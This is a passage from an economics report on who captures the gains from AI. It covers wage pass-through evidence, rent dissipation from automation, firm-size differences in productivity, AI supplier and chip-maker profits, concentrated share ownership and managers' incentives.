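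Exposed employees' wage growth was roughly 6 to 7 points worse at firms that were cutting staff, a gap larger than the average gain. That gain went to people such as economists, management analysts and health-records specialists, few of whom are working class. Because the study compares colleagues, it can't show whether a firm's whole staff got a raise. It mostly covers the period before ChatGPT, when firms often had to build AI with help from their own employees. A firm that buys a finished chatbot needs its staff less. But Chequer and colleagues argue that AI still needs data that workers generate, which gives those workers some bargaining power.

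Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, matched European firms with similar American ones and estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% in the short run. Employment did not change, and employees of adopting firms earned more. This is the most favourable of the three results for workers. But the gain came from firms investing more capital per worker, so some of it has to pay for the new equipment and software before anyone can share the rest. Medium-sized and large firms gained most.

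### When other jobs get worse

None of these comparisons can detect a general fall in outside options. Economists have to compare whole occupations to do that. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) compared occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th, in American industries that depend on office and professional work, such as finance, software and administrative services.

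By 2025 the median hourly wage in occupations more exposed to AI had fallen 4.9% relative to less exposed ones, according to government survey data. Pay for newly filled jobs, which adjusts faster, had fallen 10.8% by the first half of 2026. Employment did not differ measurably between the two groups. The yearly rate at which people in exposed occupations moved straight to another employer fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. The number who left and stayed out of work did not rise.

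That combination suggests that employees keep their jobs but have fewer other jobs to move to, so the firm can pay them less without losing them. Azar and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly a higher advertised wage reduces the chance that someone leaves. The link weakened after ChatGPT's release, most of all in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The relative fall in starting pay by 2026 was 7.5% for junior positions, 3.2% for mid-level positions, and too small to distinguish from zero for senior ones. "Junior" refers to rank, and junior employees over 40 lost at least as much as younger ones. This matters for clerical workers, many of whom spend their whole careers in junior positions.

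These results call for caution, partly because the study measures which occupations AI could affect, not which firms use it. The main figure for starting pay is partly modelled from other data, although wages advertised in job postings also fell, by 8.7%. In the government data, the average fall since 2022 shrinks from 4.6% to about 1.3% without the statistical weights that make high- and low-exposure occupations more comparable. In American payroll records up to June 2026, base pay also hardly changes with exposure. Starting pay might react first, but that doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the government survey also covers existing staff. In Denmark, the 11 exposed occupations kept the same 20% share of the country's total earnings until the end of 2024.

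If the American estimate is roughly right, many employees are in the third row of the table. They may well produce more with AI and even receive a share of the gain, but the fall in what other employers offer lowers their pay by more than that share raises it.

### Slow or absent?

The lack of raises in Denmark could mean that employers will share the gains later or not at all. Slow wage-setting doesn't explain a delay well. Most of the Danish workers negotiate pay every year, so they had time for about two rounds by the end of 2024, and individual earnings changed a great deal for other reasons. American firms that won valuable patents raised pay at about the same time as their productivity rose.

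A better explanation for a delay is that employers had little to share yet. The average saving was only 2.8% of hours, and firms were still spending money and time on making AI work. Of the new tasks that chatbots created for Danish workers, 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace and 35% involved checking its output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to earlier technologies such as computers, where firms invested for years before the benefits appeared in the statistics. Managers also can't reward gains they don't know about, and even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one for their job.

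On this view, pass-through should rise as gains get larger, and gains probably have grown now that firms can use agents as well as chatbots. But agents could also weaken employees' position, since an agent that does the work alone makes the firm less dependent on the person who used to do it. The German employers' plans are a reason for caution, because they expected a gain and were short of clerks but still planned almost no extra pay.

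Pay records for 2025 and 2026 should help settle the question, particularly for heavy AI users at firms whose profits have clearly risen. If raises were held back only because the gains were small, these workers' earnings should have started to pull ahead of their colleagues'. Chequer and colleagues have already linked American tax records for 2024 to a survey of firms that adopted chatbots, and in July 2026 they were waiting for the Census Bureau to clear the results for release.

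## Why automation falls on jobs that pay above the market rate

Pay above the market rate, called a worker rent, benefits the employee but makes the job expensive. A firm that can automate only some of its jobs saves the most by starting with the expensive ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that American firms did this on a large scale between 1980 and 2016. They call the result "rent dissipation". People who lose these jobs usually end up in others that pay less, and some of the machines that replace them cost more than the value of what those workers can produce elsewhere. All of the evidence predates generative AI.

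### What the firm counts and what it leaves out

Suppose a job pays $50 an hour, the employee's next best job pays $37, and a machine could do the same work for $45. Because the machine costs less than the wage, the firm buys it and saves $5 an hour. The employee moves to the other job and loses $13 an hour, so the firm and the employee together are $8 an hour worse off.

Counting resources gives the same answer. Building and running the machine uses up $45 of other people's work and materials, while the freed employee produces only $37 of something else. The firm automates anyway because it saves the whole $50 wage, including $13 of rent that is a cost to the firm but not to the economy.

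| Machine's cost per hour | Firm saves | Employee loses | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $5 | $13 | −$8 |
| $35 | $15 | $13 | +$2 |
| $25 | $25 | $13 | +$12 |

Automation is wasteful whenever the machine costs between $37 and $50. If it costs less than $37, the economy gains, but the employee still loses $13. In the table, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the employee finds the $37 job at once. A spell of unemployment would add to the loss.

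No firm would buy the $45 machine to replace somebody who does the same work for $37. Suppose inventors develop machines for many tasks, at costs spread evenly between $30 and $60 an hour. Firms would automate two-thirds of the tasks that pay $50 but less than a quarter of those that pay $37. In almost two-thirds of the $50 tasks they automated, the machine would cost more than $37 and the economy would lose. The inventors in this example don't favour well-paid tasks, so the bias comes from firms' choices of which machines to buy.

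Moving workers out of overpaid jobs makes an economy less efficient. A firm hires until the last hour of work brings in as much as it costs, so the last hour in the $50 job produces $50 of value and the last hour in the other job produces $37. The economy would produce more if more people did the $50 job, but automation moves people out of it.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the wage stays fixed. The employee would rather accept $44 than lose the job, and at $44 the firm would have no reason to buy the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that something prevents this deal, such as a union contract, a licensing rule or a norm about fair pay. The firm may also be paying extra to stop people slacking or quitting, and a pay cut would undermine that. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the waste disappears if the firm and its workers can bargain over pay and jobs together.

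Pay can also fall across the whole market, because displaced workers looking for jobs push wages down. *The AI Layoff Trap* explains that this reduces the saving from further automation. If all pay in the example fell by 10%, the $50 job would pay $45 and the firm would no longer gain from automating it. Lower wages do not remove the paper's other reason to expect too much automation, which is that displaced workers spend less and each firm loses only a fraction of the sales that its own layoffs destroy.

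### American wages from 1980 to 2016

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They could not observe which tasks each group lost to machines, so they inferred the losses from the fall in the labour share of 49 industries. They kept the part of the fall that tracked the spread of robots, specialised machinery and software, and assigned it to the groups that did the most routine work in each industry in 1980. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

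For every 10% of its tasks that a group lost to automation, its average pay fell by about 20% relative to other groups, after adjusting for education, gender and changes in industry. Within each group, pay fell by about 16% from the 5th to the 40th percentile of the group's own pay range, and by 25 to 30% between the 70th and 90th. The fall stayed unusually large up to the 95th percentile, but at the 99th it was about as small as at the bottom.

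Rent dissipation would produce this pattern. People near the bottom of a group earn no premium over the market rate, so their pay falls only because demand for the whole group falls. Those higher up also lose their premium, except at the very top, where machines can't do the jobs. The percentiles rank people within a group, so a welder could be at the 85th percentile among people of the same age and schooling and still earn less than most graduates.

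The extra losses higher up imply how large the rents were. If 10% of a group's members lose jobs that paid 37% above their alternatives, the group's average pay falls by a further 3.7%, which is what Acemoglu and Restrepo found. As a check, they measured the rent in each job directly and looked at whether exposed groups moved out of high-rent jobs:

| Measure of the rent in a job | Implied premium in automated jobs |
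|---|---|
| What the group earned in that industry and occupation in 1980, compared with its average | 39% |
| How much pay people lose when they are laid off and find another job | 20% |
| How rarely people leave for another employer | 28% |
| How rarely people quit into unemployment | 45% |

The last two pieces of evidence rest on the idea that people seldom quit a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. From all this evidence, Acemoglu and Restrepo settle on a premium of 35%, which is how much more $50 is than $37.

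In a model of the whole economy, automation explains 52% of the growth in pay differences between the 500 groups since 1980, and lost rents account for 10 of those 52 percentage points. The people whose jobs disappear bear the entire loss of rents, while other workers absorb more than half of the fall in demand for labor because displaced people compete for their jobs.

In the model, real pay for men without a college degree falls 8.0% over the period, or 2.4% without the lost rents. Their pay actually fell 6.5%. The average worker gained only 0.5% from automation, but would have gained 4.5% without the lost rents.

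The effect on productivity was similarly small. Cheaper production should have raised the output from a given amount of labour and equipment by 3%, but the move out of jobs that paid above the market rate cancelled 60 to 90% of that. GDP still rose by 14%, almost entirely because the economy used more machines. Consumption rose by less than 0.5% in the central estimate.

Dizikes (2026), in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, describes the 52% as a share of the growth in income inequality. That is too broad, because the figure leaves out pay differences within the groups and all income from capital. The estimates have also changed along with the method. In slides from July 2023, also titled *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2023) attributed 60% of the change in the wage structure to automation and 16% to lost rents.

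### Where the estimates are weakest

The productivity result depends heavily on the assumption that automating a task saved 30% of its cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo take that figure from an estimate for industrial robots in factories and apply it to every industry and kind of worker. In the example, a 30% saving means the machine costs $35. The firm saves $15 and the employee loses $13, so the loss cancels 87% of the saving, close to the 90% from the full model. If office software saved 50%, as in the table's last row, the loss would cancel only about half. With a 20% saving, automation would have made the economy poorer.

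The result also depends on the size of the premium. If the premium is 20% instead of 35%, lost rents cancel about 60% of the gain, the lower end of the published range. If it is 50%, automation reduces productivity.

Rents are hard to separate from extra pay for unpleasant or dangerous work. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for job quality with a 1977 survey, but they could only apply it by industry, so a steel company's furnace workers and its accounts staff get the same score. The adjustment lowers the 37% estimate to 28%. Quit rates are a better guide, since people have no special reason to stay in a job whose high pay only makes up for danger. But the researchers used 1980 pay differences between industries and occupations to convert quit rates into pay, so those estimates are not fully independent of the 39% one. A conversion based on another study gives a similar figure, 31%.

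The estimate is also sensitive to the assumption that workers at the 30th percentile of each group earn no rents. Using the 20th percentile instead, and adjusting for the share of each group that worked in manufacturing, lowers the premium to 19%. Adjusting for job quality as well lowers it to 7%. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider the manufacturing adjustment severe, because the loss of well-paid factory jobs is part of what they want to explain.

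Between 60 and 80% of the rent losses occurred between 1980 and 1990. For 1990 to 2016, the estimate based on pay within groups is close to zero, though the other measures still show people moving out of high-rent jobs. Firms may have automated the jobs with the largest rents first, as the theory predicts. But the 1980s also brought a deep recession in American manufacturing and a rapid decline in union membership, and their effects are hard to separate from those of automation, even with Acemoglu and Restrepo's adjustments.

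### Are high wages rents or a return to skill?

Many economists would explain the $50 wage differently. Two people with the same age and schooling may differ in ability, and employers can see differences that surveys do not record. The reason for the high wage determines who loses when the $45 machine arrives:

| Why the job pays $50 | What happens | Firm | Employee | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
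| Rent | Employee moves to a $37 job | +$5 | −$13 | −$8 |
| Ability that any employer would pay for | Employee moves to another $50 job | +$5 | 0 | +$5 |
| Danger or discomfort | Employee moves to a safer $37 job | +$5 | 0 | +$5 |
| Skill useful only in this task | Pay falls to $45 and the employee stays | +$5 | −$5 | 0 |

Skill can therefore explain why well-paid employees lose from automation, but only a rent makes the machine wasteful.

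Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether pay gaps between industries come from the industries or from the workers' abilities. In 1988 Alan Krueger and Lawrence Summers found that when people changed industry, their pay changed by about as much as the gap between the industries would predict, which suggests that the gaps come from the industries. Two years later Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel found that pay changed by only about a third of the predicted amount, and they attributed most of the gaps to ability. *Does Unmeasured Ability Explain Inter-Industry Wage Differentials?* points out that such comparisons assume every industry rewards ability equally. If people move to industries where their talents are worth more, the change in their pay reflects both their talents and the industry's premium.

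Better data support an answer between the two positions. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2023), in *Industry Wage Differentials*, followed American workers between employers from 2010 to 2018 and estimated how much more or less each workplace paid the same person than other workplaces did. Ordinary comparisons of similar-looking workers overstated the industry premiums by about 20%. Comparisons of people who changed industry, which both sides had trusted, understated them. People who move to a better-paying industry have often left one of the best-paying firms in the old industry for one of the lower-paying firms in the new one, so their change in pay understates the gap between the industries.

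If the same 20% applied to jobs in 1980, the 39% premium would shrink to about 32%, which is still large. But an employer's premium is not always a rent. Coal mining is the highest-paying industry in Card and colleagues' data, and some of that pay probably compensates for danger.

Studies of laid-off workers give less support to the rent explanation. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Loss*, examined people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. About 70% moved to employers that paid the same premium or a higher one, yet their hourly pay still fell substantially. Lost employer premiums explained only 17% of the fall in earnings. More than half of the wage loss came from losing a good match between worker and employer. *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses* attributes 24% of long-run losses to lost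 employer premiums, though the share is up to half for people laid off from manufacturing firms.

These results weaken the estimate based on pay after a layoff, because much of the pay that workers lose was not an employer's premium. The loss to the worker is just as large. Whether replacing a well-matched employee is wasteful depends on whether pay could have fallen enough to save the job.

A fall in pay among the best-paid members of a group does not prove that they were paid above the market rate. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks and linked the results to US earnings records. Labour-saving technology reduced earnings among manual and office workers alike, whatever their age or their pay relative to their peers. Technology that makes workers more productive raised total pay in the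 affected jobs and helped newcomers, but it reduced the earnings of existing workers, mainly those who were older, better paid and in office jobs. Kogan and colleagues attribute these losses to skills tied to older technology.

Some of the 35% is very probably rent, since careful studies still find that some employers pay more than others after accounting for workers' ability. The evidence that well-paid members of exposed groups lost ground is much stronger than the evidence that replacing them cancelled up to 90% of the productivity gain.

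### Could AI repeat the pattern in office jobs?

Acemoglu told Dizikes that a firm can "reduce costs while reducing productivity". Dizikes gives the example of call-centre technology that makes a business less productive but, by cutting the wage bill, more profitable. AI would have this effect across office work only under several conditions.

This explanation applies to office work only if office jobs pay above the market rate. Some do. Long-serving staff at American firms with valuable patents, for example, earned large premiums. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the premium in automated jobs at 32% for groups without college degrees, which include many clerical workers. Their estimate for college-educated groups is similar, but so imprecise that the true figure could be zero.

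Employers would also have to use AI to replace the workers who earn more than the market rate. So far, though, American payroll data and the study of Danish adopters mostly show firms hiring fewer young people, and new recruits usually earn the smallest premiums. Firms may find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss experienced staff. The premiums could still disappear later if fewer beginners move up into well-paid posts.

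The argument that automation falls on jobs paying above the market rate depends on their pay being too rigid to fall. Azar and colleagues found that American starting pay fell in occupations exposed to AI, which suggests that at least some office pay can adjust. If it falls far enough, employees keep their jobs and nothing is wasted, though they still lose income. Firms that pay extra because they cannot watch their staff could also use monitoring software to cut that extra pay without replacing anyone.

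AI would also have to take the expert tasks, since pay can rise when it takes only the routine ones. MIT Sloan notes that managers have some influence over this because they can design specialised roles around the expert tasks.

The waste also depends on AI costing only a little less to provide than the employee's wage. Suppose an AI supplier charges $45 an hour to replace the $50 employee, but providing the service costs it only $5. The firm saves $5, the employee loses $13 and the supplier makes $40. The employee loses as much as with an expensive machine, but the economy gains $32, and most of the gain is the supplier's profit.

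Payroll records could show whether AI is eroding rents, the part of pay above the market rate. If it is, then among people of similar age and education in occupations exposed to AI, pay would fall most for those who used to earn more than their peers, and those who lost their jobs would move to employers with higher quit rates. If AI is mainly reducing demand for office work, pay would fall by similar percentages for higher and lower earners within each group.

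## Which owners and managers receive the profits

When AI cuts a firm's costs, the owners keep the saving only while rivals can't match it. Some firms have data that nobody else has, some are large enough to use AI better, and some sell AI and face few competitors. Their owners could gain far more than the owner of a corner shop or an employee with a few shares in a pension account.

### How competition moves a saving to customers

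Suppose bookkeeping firms charge $100 to prepare a small company's accounts, just enough to cover wages, rent and a normal return for the owners. AI then cuts that cost to $80, including the price of the software.

| Who can use the AI | Price | Customers gain | Firms using AI gain | AI supplier's extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Just under $100 | Almost nothing | Almost $20 | $0 |
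| Every firm | $80 | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Large firms, which can't yet serve everybody | $100 | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| Every firm, but a sole supplier adds a $20 fee | $100 | $0 | $0 | $20 |

In the third row, the price stays at $100 because it has to cover the costs of the small bookkeepers that customers still need. Once the large firms have grown enough to serve everybody, the price falls to $80 and the small firms close.

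Real firms usually fall between these cases. A bookkeeping firm with loyal clients might always charge 25% above cost. If its cost per job fell from $100 to $80, its price would fall from $125 to $100 and its profit per job from $25 to $20. Its total profit would rise only if the lower price brought in more than 25% more work.

Gains can also take years to reach customers. Gregory Daco, an economist at EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that large, vertically integrated firms capture the gains first in almost every technological revolution. In the 1990s the gains spread quickly through cheaper software, and wage growth followed. Roytburg cautions that the gains from AI may not follow the same timetable.

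A firm that buys its AI can still have a lasting advantage if it adds something that rivals can't buy. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, gives the example of the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. In 2025 KPMG took an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone and connected it to 200,000 pages of its own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. A competitor can buy the same assistant but not the archive, so KPMG's partners, who both manage and own the business, can keep much of the gain. (The example comes from the World Economic Forum, and firms seldom publicise the projects that failed.)

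### Large firms and small businesses

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 748 senior finance executives at American firms between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They asked how AI had changed each firm's results in 2025 and what change the executives expected in 2026. A large firm here has at least 500 employees.

| Average change due to AI | Small, 2025 | Small, 2026 | Large, 2025 | Large, 2026 |
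|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives judged it | +1.67% | +2.97% | +2.10% | +3.06% |
| Revenue | +0.54% | +1.82% | +1.04% | +1.83% |
| Employment | −0.01% | +0.08% | −0.01% | −0.70% |
| Revenue per worker (revenue minus employment) | +0.55% | +1.74% | +1.05% | +2.53% |

Executives at small firms thought AI had helped their staff nearly as much as executives at large firms did, but large firms gained about twice as much revenue per worker in 2025. For 2026, both groups expected the same rise in revenue. Large firms expected to stay ahead in revenue per worker only because they planned to employ fewer people.

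The gains also differed by industry. In 2025 revenue per worker rose by about 0.8% in finance and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services such as retail. Among firms that had invested in AI or planned to, the expected gain for 2026 ranged from 1.8% in manufacturing to 3.3% in finance.

These small percentage gains can raise profit much faster than revenue. Executives expected AI to change labour cost per employee by less than half a percent, so almost none of the extra revenue would go to higher pay. At the rates large firms expected for 2026, a firm with 500 employees, $100m of revenue, $30m of wages and $10m of profit would take in an extra $1.8m and save $0.2m on wages. The median large firm planned to spend $0.3m on AI, which would leave about $1.7m. If other costs stayed the same, profit would rise 17%.

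These are forecasts, and executives can't observe how much of their sales growth comes from AI, though the same respondents have forecast their total sales accurately in the past. A more serious problem is that one firm's extra revenue may come from its rivals. The gains were largest at firms that bought AI to develop products or reach customers, and firms that bought it to cut costs showed no clear gain. If every firm uses AI to find customers, many of these gains would cancel out. Baslandze and colleagues also note that their measure counts a rise in a firm's prices as a rise in productivity.

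European data show a wider gap between large and small firms. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* found that adoption raised output per worker by 4% on average. The gain was about 8% at firms with 250 or more employees and 4% at those with 50 to 249. Estimates for firms with fewer than 50 employees were negative, but not distinguishable from zero. The data cover 2019 to 2024, and the survey counted big data analytics as AI, so much of the effect probably comes from software older than chatbots.

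The study's method probably overstates the effect. Because well-run firms adopt more AI, the economists predicted each European firm's adoption from what similar American firms had done, rather than comparing adopters with non-adopters. But they chose those American firms partly by whether the European firm innovated and tracked its performance closely, and firms that do both are likely to be more productive with or without AI.

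Small firms may also lack the money to invest in the training, software and data that make AI useful. In the European data, each extra percentage point of its assets that a firm invested in training raised its gain from AI by 5.9 points, and each extra point invested in software and data raised it by 2.4. Large firms can spread the cost of a training course or a data system over more sales.

Very small businesses face a different problem, because a general chatbot costs them little but the owner has to judge its advice. Nicholas Otis and four co-authors ran the Kenyan trial that Imas described, in which an AI adviser helped stronger businesses and hurt weaker ones. The businesses included farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés. Half of the owners received advice over WhatsApp from an assistant built on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and the other half received standard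 training guides. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the authors works, the researchers surveyed revenue and profit for about two and a half months.

The published study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the weaker businesses' loss at nearly 10%, slightly more than Imas reported. The gap between weak and strong businesses is better established than the gain for strong ones.

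Imas reported that the weaker owners in the trial had asked about harder problems. In the published study, however, the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, according to Columbia Business School. A trader who buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 makes 20 on each sale. After a 10% price cut, the trader makes 10 and has to sell twice as many to earn the same. If sales rise by less than that, the business loses profit, but customers still gain from the lower price.

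The assistant cost only a few dollars per person, so almost any owner could afford it. Stronger owners probably did better because they could tell which advice suited their business. If so, cheap AI could widen the income gap between small business owners, at least until it gives better advice or comes with human coaching. Co-author David Holtz thinks the assistant needs only a few changes to help most owners.

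### AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers

Most firms rent their AI. In *AI, productivity, and work*, a June 2026 summary of the executive survey, subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones. The rest went mostly to in-house development and hardware. Renting lets a firm use AI without building anything, but the firm must regularly pay suppliers out of its income.

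AI suppliers' share of the gains is still small. The median firm in the survey had $46m of revenue and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. If AI raised its revenue by 1.8%, the average for the sample, the firm would take in about $830,000 more and spend about 4% of that on AI. This comparison favors AI, because extra sales bring extra costs and the gain is a forecast. But it suggests that suppliers still charge far less than customers think AI is worth. Competition between suppliers would explain this, as would a deliberate choice to charge little now and more later, once customers depend on the product.

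Investors value AI developers mainly for the profits they expect later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. If investors want a return of 8% a year and the company pays no dividends, it would have to be worth about $3.8 trillion in ten years. At a valuation of 20 times annual profit, it would need to earn about $190 billion a year by then.

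The share price reflects investors' expectations, which change quickly. Within a week the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. The company's income can't have changed that much in two weeks. The offering covered only about 5% of the company, so most of the gain from the 17% first-day rise went to people and firms that already owned it.

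Alphabet and Meta are spending cash now in the hope of similar profits. For 2026, Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune. The Next Web reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the building boom has pushed both companies into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on buildings and equipment than their operations bring in.

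A company in that position can still report a profit, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If it buys $100 billion of servers that last five years, it records a cost of $20 billion in the first year. Its owners receive the reported profit in full only if the servers keep earning enough to cover their cost.

Chip makers take less of this risk, since their customers pay for the equipment whether or not it earns a profit. Much of the money leaves the United States. Net imports of large computers, the customs category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, according to figures in Roytburg. Some of that money returns to the American companies that design the chips. Shareholders in chip companies could still lose heavily if data-centre construction slows, because share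 prices also reflect expected future orders.

### Who owns the shares

Profits that stay in companies belong to their shareholders. The Federal Reserve groups American households by wealth and estimates what each group owns. The table shows how much of all shares and mutual funds held outside pension accounts each group owned in the third quarter of 2025. It covers the whole stock market, not only AI companies.

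| Households by wealth | Share of shares and funds |
|---|---|
| Poorer half | 1.1% |
| Next 40% | 11.6% |
| Next 9% | about 37% |
| Next 0.9% | about 27% |
| Richest 0.1% | about 24% |

The Federal Reserve publishes the first two percentages directly. The last three divide the remaining 87% in proportion to the dollar amounts in the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026) and the matching series for the next 9% and the richest 0.1%. The richest 1% owned about half of the market. More recent reports give similar figures. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) puts the richest tenth's share at 88% in November 2026.

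Households between the 50th and 90th percentiles held 21.2% of shares and funds in 2002, nearly twice the percentage they hold now, according to the Federal Reserve. Part of the fall may reflect a move into workplace pension accounts, which are spread much more evenly. In the first quarter of 2026, the richest 1% held about 12% of the money in these accounts, including 1.2% held by the richest 0.1%.

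These shares are estimates. The Federal Reserve surveys household wealth only every three years, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. It fills in the quarters between surveys and forecasts those after the latest one, so if a group of households recently sold its stocks or bought many AI stocks, the estimates would not reflect that until the next survey.

In the second quarter of 2026, the value of the shares that households own, directly or through funds and pensions, rose by $10.7 trillion, according to Federal Reserve data reported in *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (Megaw, 2026). That gain equals about a third of a year's national income, though not all of it came from AI. Since 2019, the wealth of the richest 0.1% has more than doubled, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown 68%, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from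 the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Owners also bear the risk that AI profits will disappoint. Shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The richest households would lose the most in dollars, but an employee close to retirement might find a smaller loss harder to absorb.

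### Why automation could raise the return on wealth

Share ownership would matter less if competition among investors always pushed the return on capital back to its old level. The long-run column of the 100-task economy relied on this assumption. Firms could build as many machines as they wanted at a constant cost, so workers received the whole saving from automation. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) drop that assumption in *Uneven Growth*. In their model, people supply more capital only if it pays a higher return, so automation permanently raises the return on wealth and workers receive less of the gain.

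A small rise in the return to those who finance machines can cancel a wage gain. Suppose a machine costs its user 12% of its price each year, 8% for wear and 4% as a return to whoever financed it. The table applies these rates to the economy in which machines take over three of the 60 tasks people do.

| Machine's cost compared with labour's | Wage gain if the return stays at 4% | Return at which the wage gain disappears |
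|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | +1.2% | 4.2% |
| Half | +3.7% | 4.6% |
| A fifth | +8.8% | 5.4% |
| A tenth | +12.9% | 6.1% |

A higher return on capital lowers wages because it makes every machine in the economy more expensive to use, including existing ones. Workers are least protected from this under so-so automation, which raises productivity only slightly.

Moll and his co-authors explain why people don't simply save more until the return falls back. Families lose fortunes as well as build them, through bad investments, divided inheritances or heirs who spend the money. Each year a household has some chance, p, of losing its wealth and starting again with only its pay. The economy therefore keeps losing savers, and it takes a higher return to persuade the others to hold the extra capital. In the simplest version of the model,

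return on wealth − discount rate = p × γ × net capital share

The discount rate measures how impatient people are, and γ measures how much they dislike uneven spending over time. The net capital share is the part of income, after depreciation, that goes to capital. If p is 4% a year, γ is 2 and the net capital share is 20%, the return exceeds the discount rate by 1.6 percentage points. If automation raises the net capital share to 25%, the gap widens to 2 points.

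The higher return also makes wealth more unequal. Until a household suffers a loss, its wealth, including the value of its future pay, grows each year by p times the capital share, which is 0.8% in the first case and 1% in the second. Faster growth puts households that go a long time without a loss further ahead of the others. The model's measure of inequality at the top equals the net capital share.

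In a simple model, a capital share of 20% would give the richest tenth of any top group about 16% of that group's income. In American data the richest tenth receives about half, so the model produces far too little inequality. Moll and colleagues get closer by adding risky business investments, on which some owners do much better than others. When they simulate the automation of routine jobs since 1980, the richest tenth's share of a top group's income rises from about 35% to 45%. That is roughly three-quarters of the increase that other economists have estimated in actual incomes. In the simulation, real wages fall at the bottom and in the middle.

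Interest rates on government bonds fell over the same period, which seems to contradict the model. Moll and his co-authors reply that rich households mostly own businesses and shares, and often borrow to buy them, so cheap borrowing raises their return. They estimate that the return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points after 1980.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The simulation assumes that automating routine jobs caused the whole fall in labour's share of GDP since 1980, though measurement, trade and firms' power over prices may explain part of it. Market power and other factors can also raise the return on business capital. If savers abroad finance American data centres cheaply, the return would rise less than the model predicts. The study covers routine automation before generative AI, but the current rush to build data centres is the kind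 of increase in demand for capital that it describes.

### How much of the gain owners spend

How much of the profit from AI is spent, and so becomes income for other people, depends partly on who receives it. The top tenth of earners already accounted for nearly half of US consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to an analysis by the economist Mark Zandi that CBS News reported. But economists usually estimate that wealthy households spend only a few cents a year of each extra dollar of share gains.

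If owners spent 3 cents a year of each dollar gained, the $10.7 trillion gain in the second quarter of 2026 would add about $320 billion a year to spending, or roughly 1% of national income. That is small relative to the gain, but share prices reflect many years of expected profit. If shares trade at 25 times annual profit, a $100 rise represents about $4 a year of extra profit. An owner who spends $3 a year is spending most of that extra profit, often before the company has earned it.

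Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models a whole economy in which automation produces extra profits and domestic households own only part of them. Automation lowers total consumption in the model when ownership is narrow, less skilled workers lose heavily and old equipment quickly becomes obsolete. It raises consumption when ownership is broader and productivity gains are larger. A rough check against US data on AI adoption, pay, share ownership and spending habits puts the US near the point where the effect changes from a loss to a gain. Bayraktar chose many of the model's numbers to illustrate the scenarios, so the results don't forecast what will happen, but they do give a reason to watch ownership.

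### Managers' pay and numbers

Managers who receive shares gain from AI in the same way as other owners. Suppose the example firm with $10m of revenue is listed and valued at 15 times its profit, and its chief executive owns 2% of the shares. If the firm freezes wages and sells 10% more, profit rises by $0.6m, the firm's value by $9m and the chief executive's stake by $180,000. If it cuts nine jobs instead, profit rises by $0.34m and the stake by about $100,000. If competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving to customers, the stake doesn't rise in value.

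Share awards therefore reward a manager for keeping wages down, and reward expansion more than job cuts as long as the firm can sell the extra output. They also reward luck, since a chief executive whose company has done nothing with AI still gains when enthusiasm for AI raises share prices across the market. If the company issues new shares to make the award, its other shareholders bear the cost because their stakes shrink.

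Most managers rank below chief executive. A supervisor in a claims office, for example, may receive a bonus but few shares, and could lose the job if AI makes supervision cheaper. A firm with 1,000 front-line employees and one manager for every eight people at each level needs about 144 managers. If software for scheduling and reporting lets each manager look after 12 people, the firm needs about 92, or 36% fewer, for the same number of front-line employees. AI could also increase the number of managers needed if they have to check what AI agents produce.

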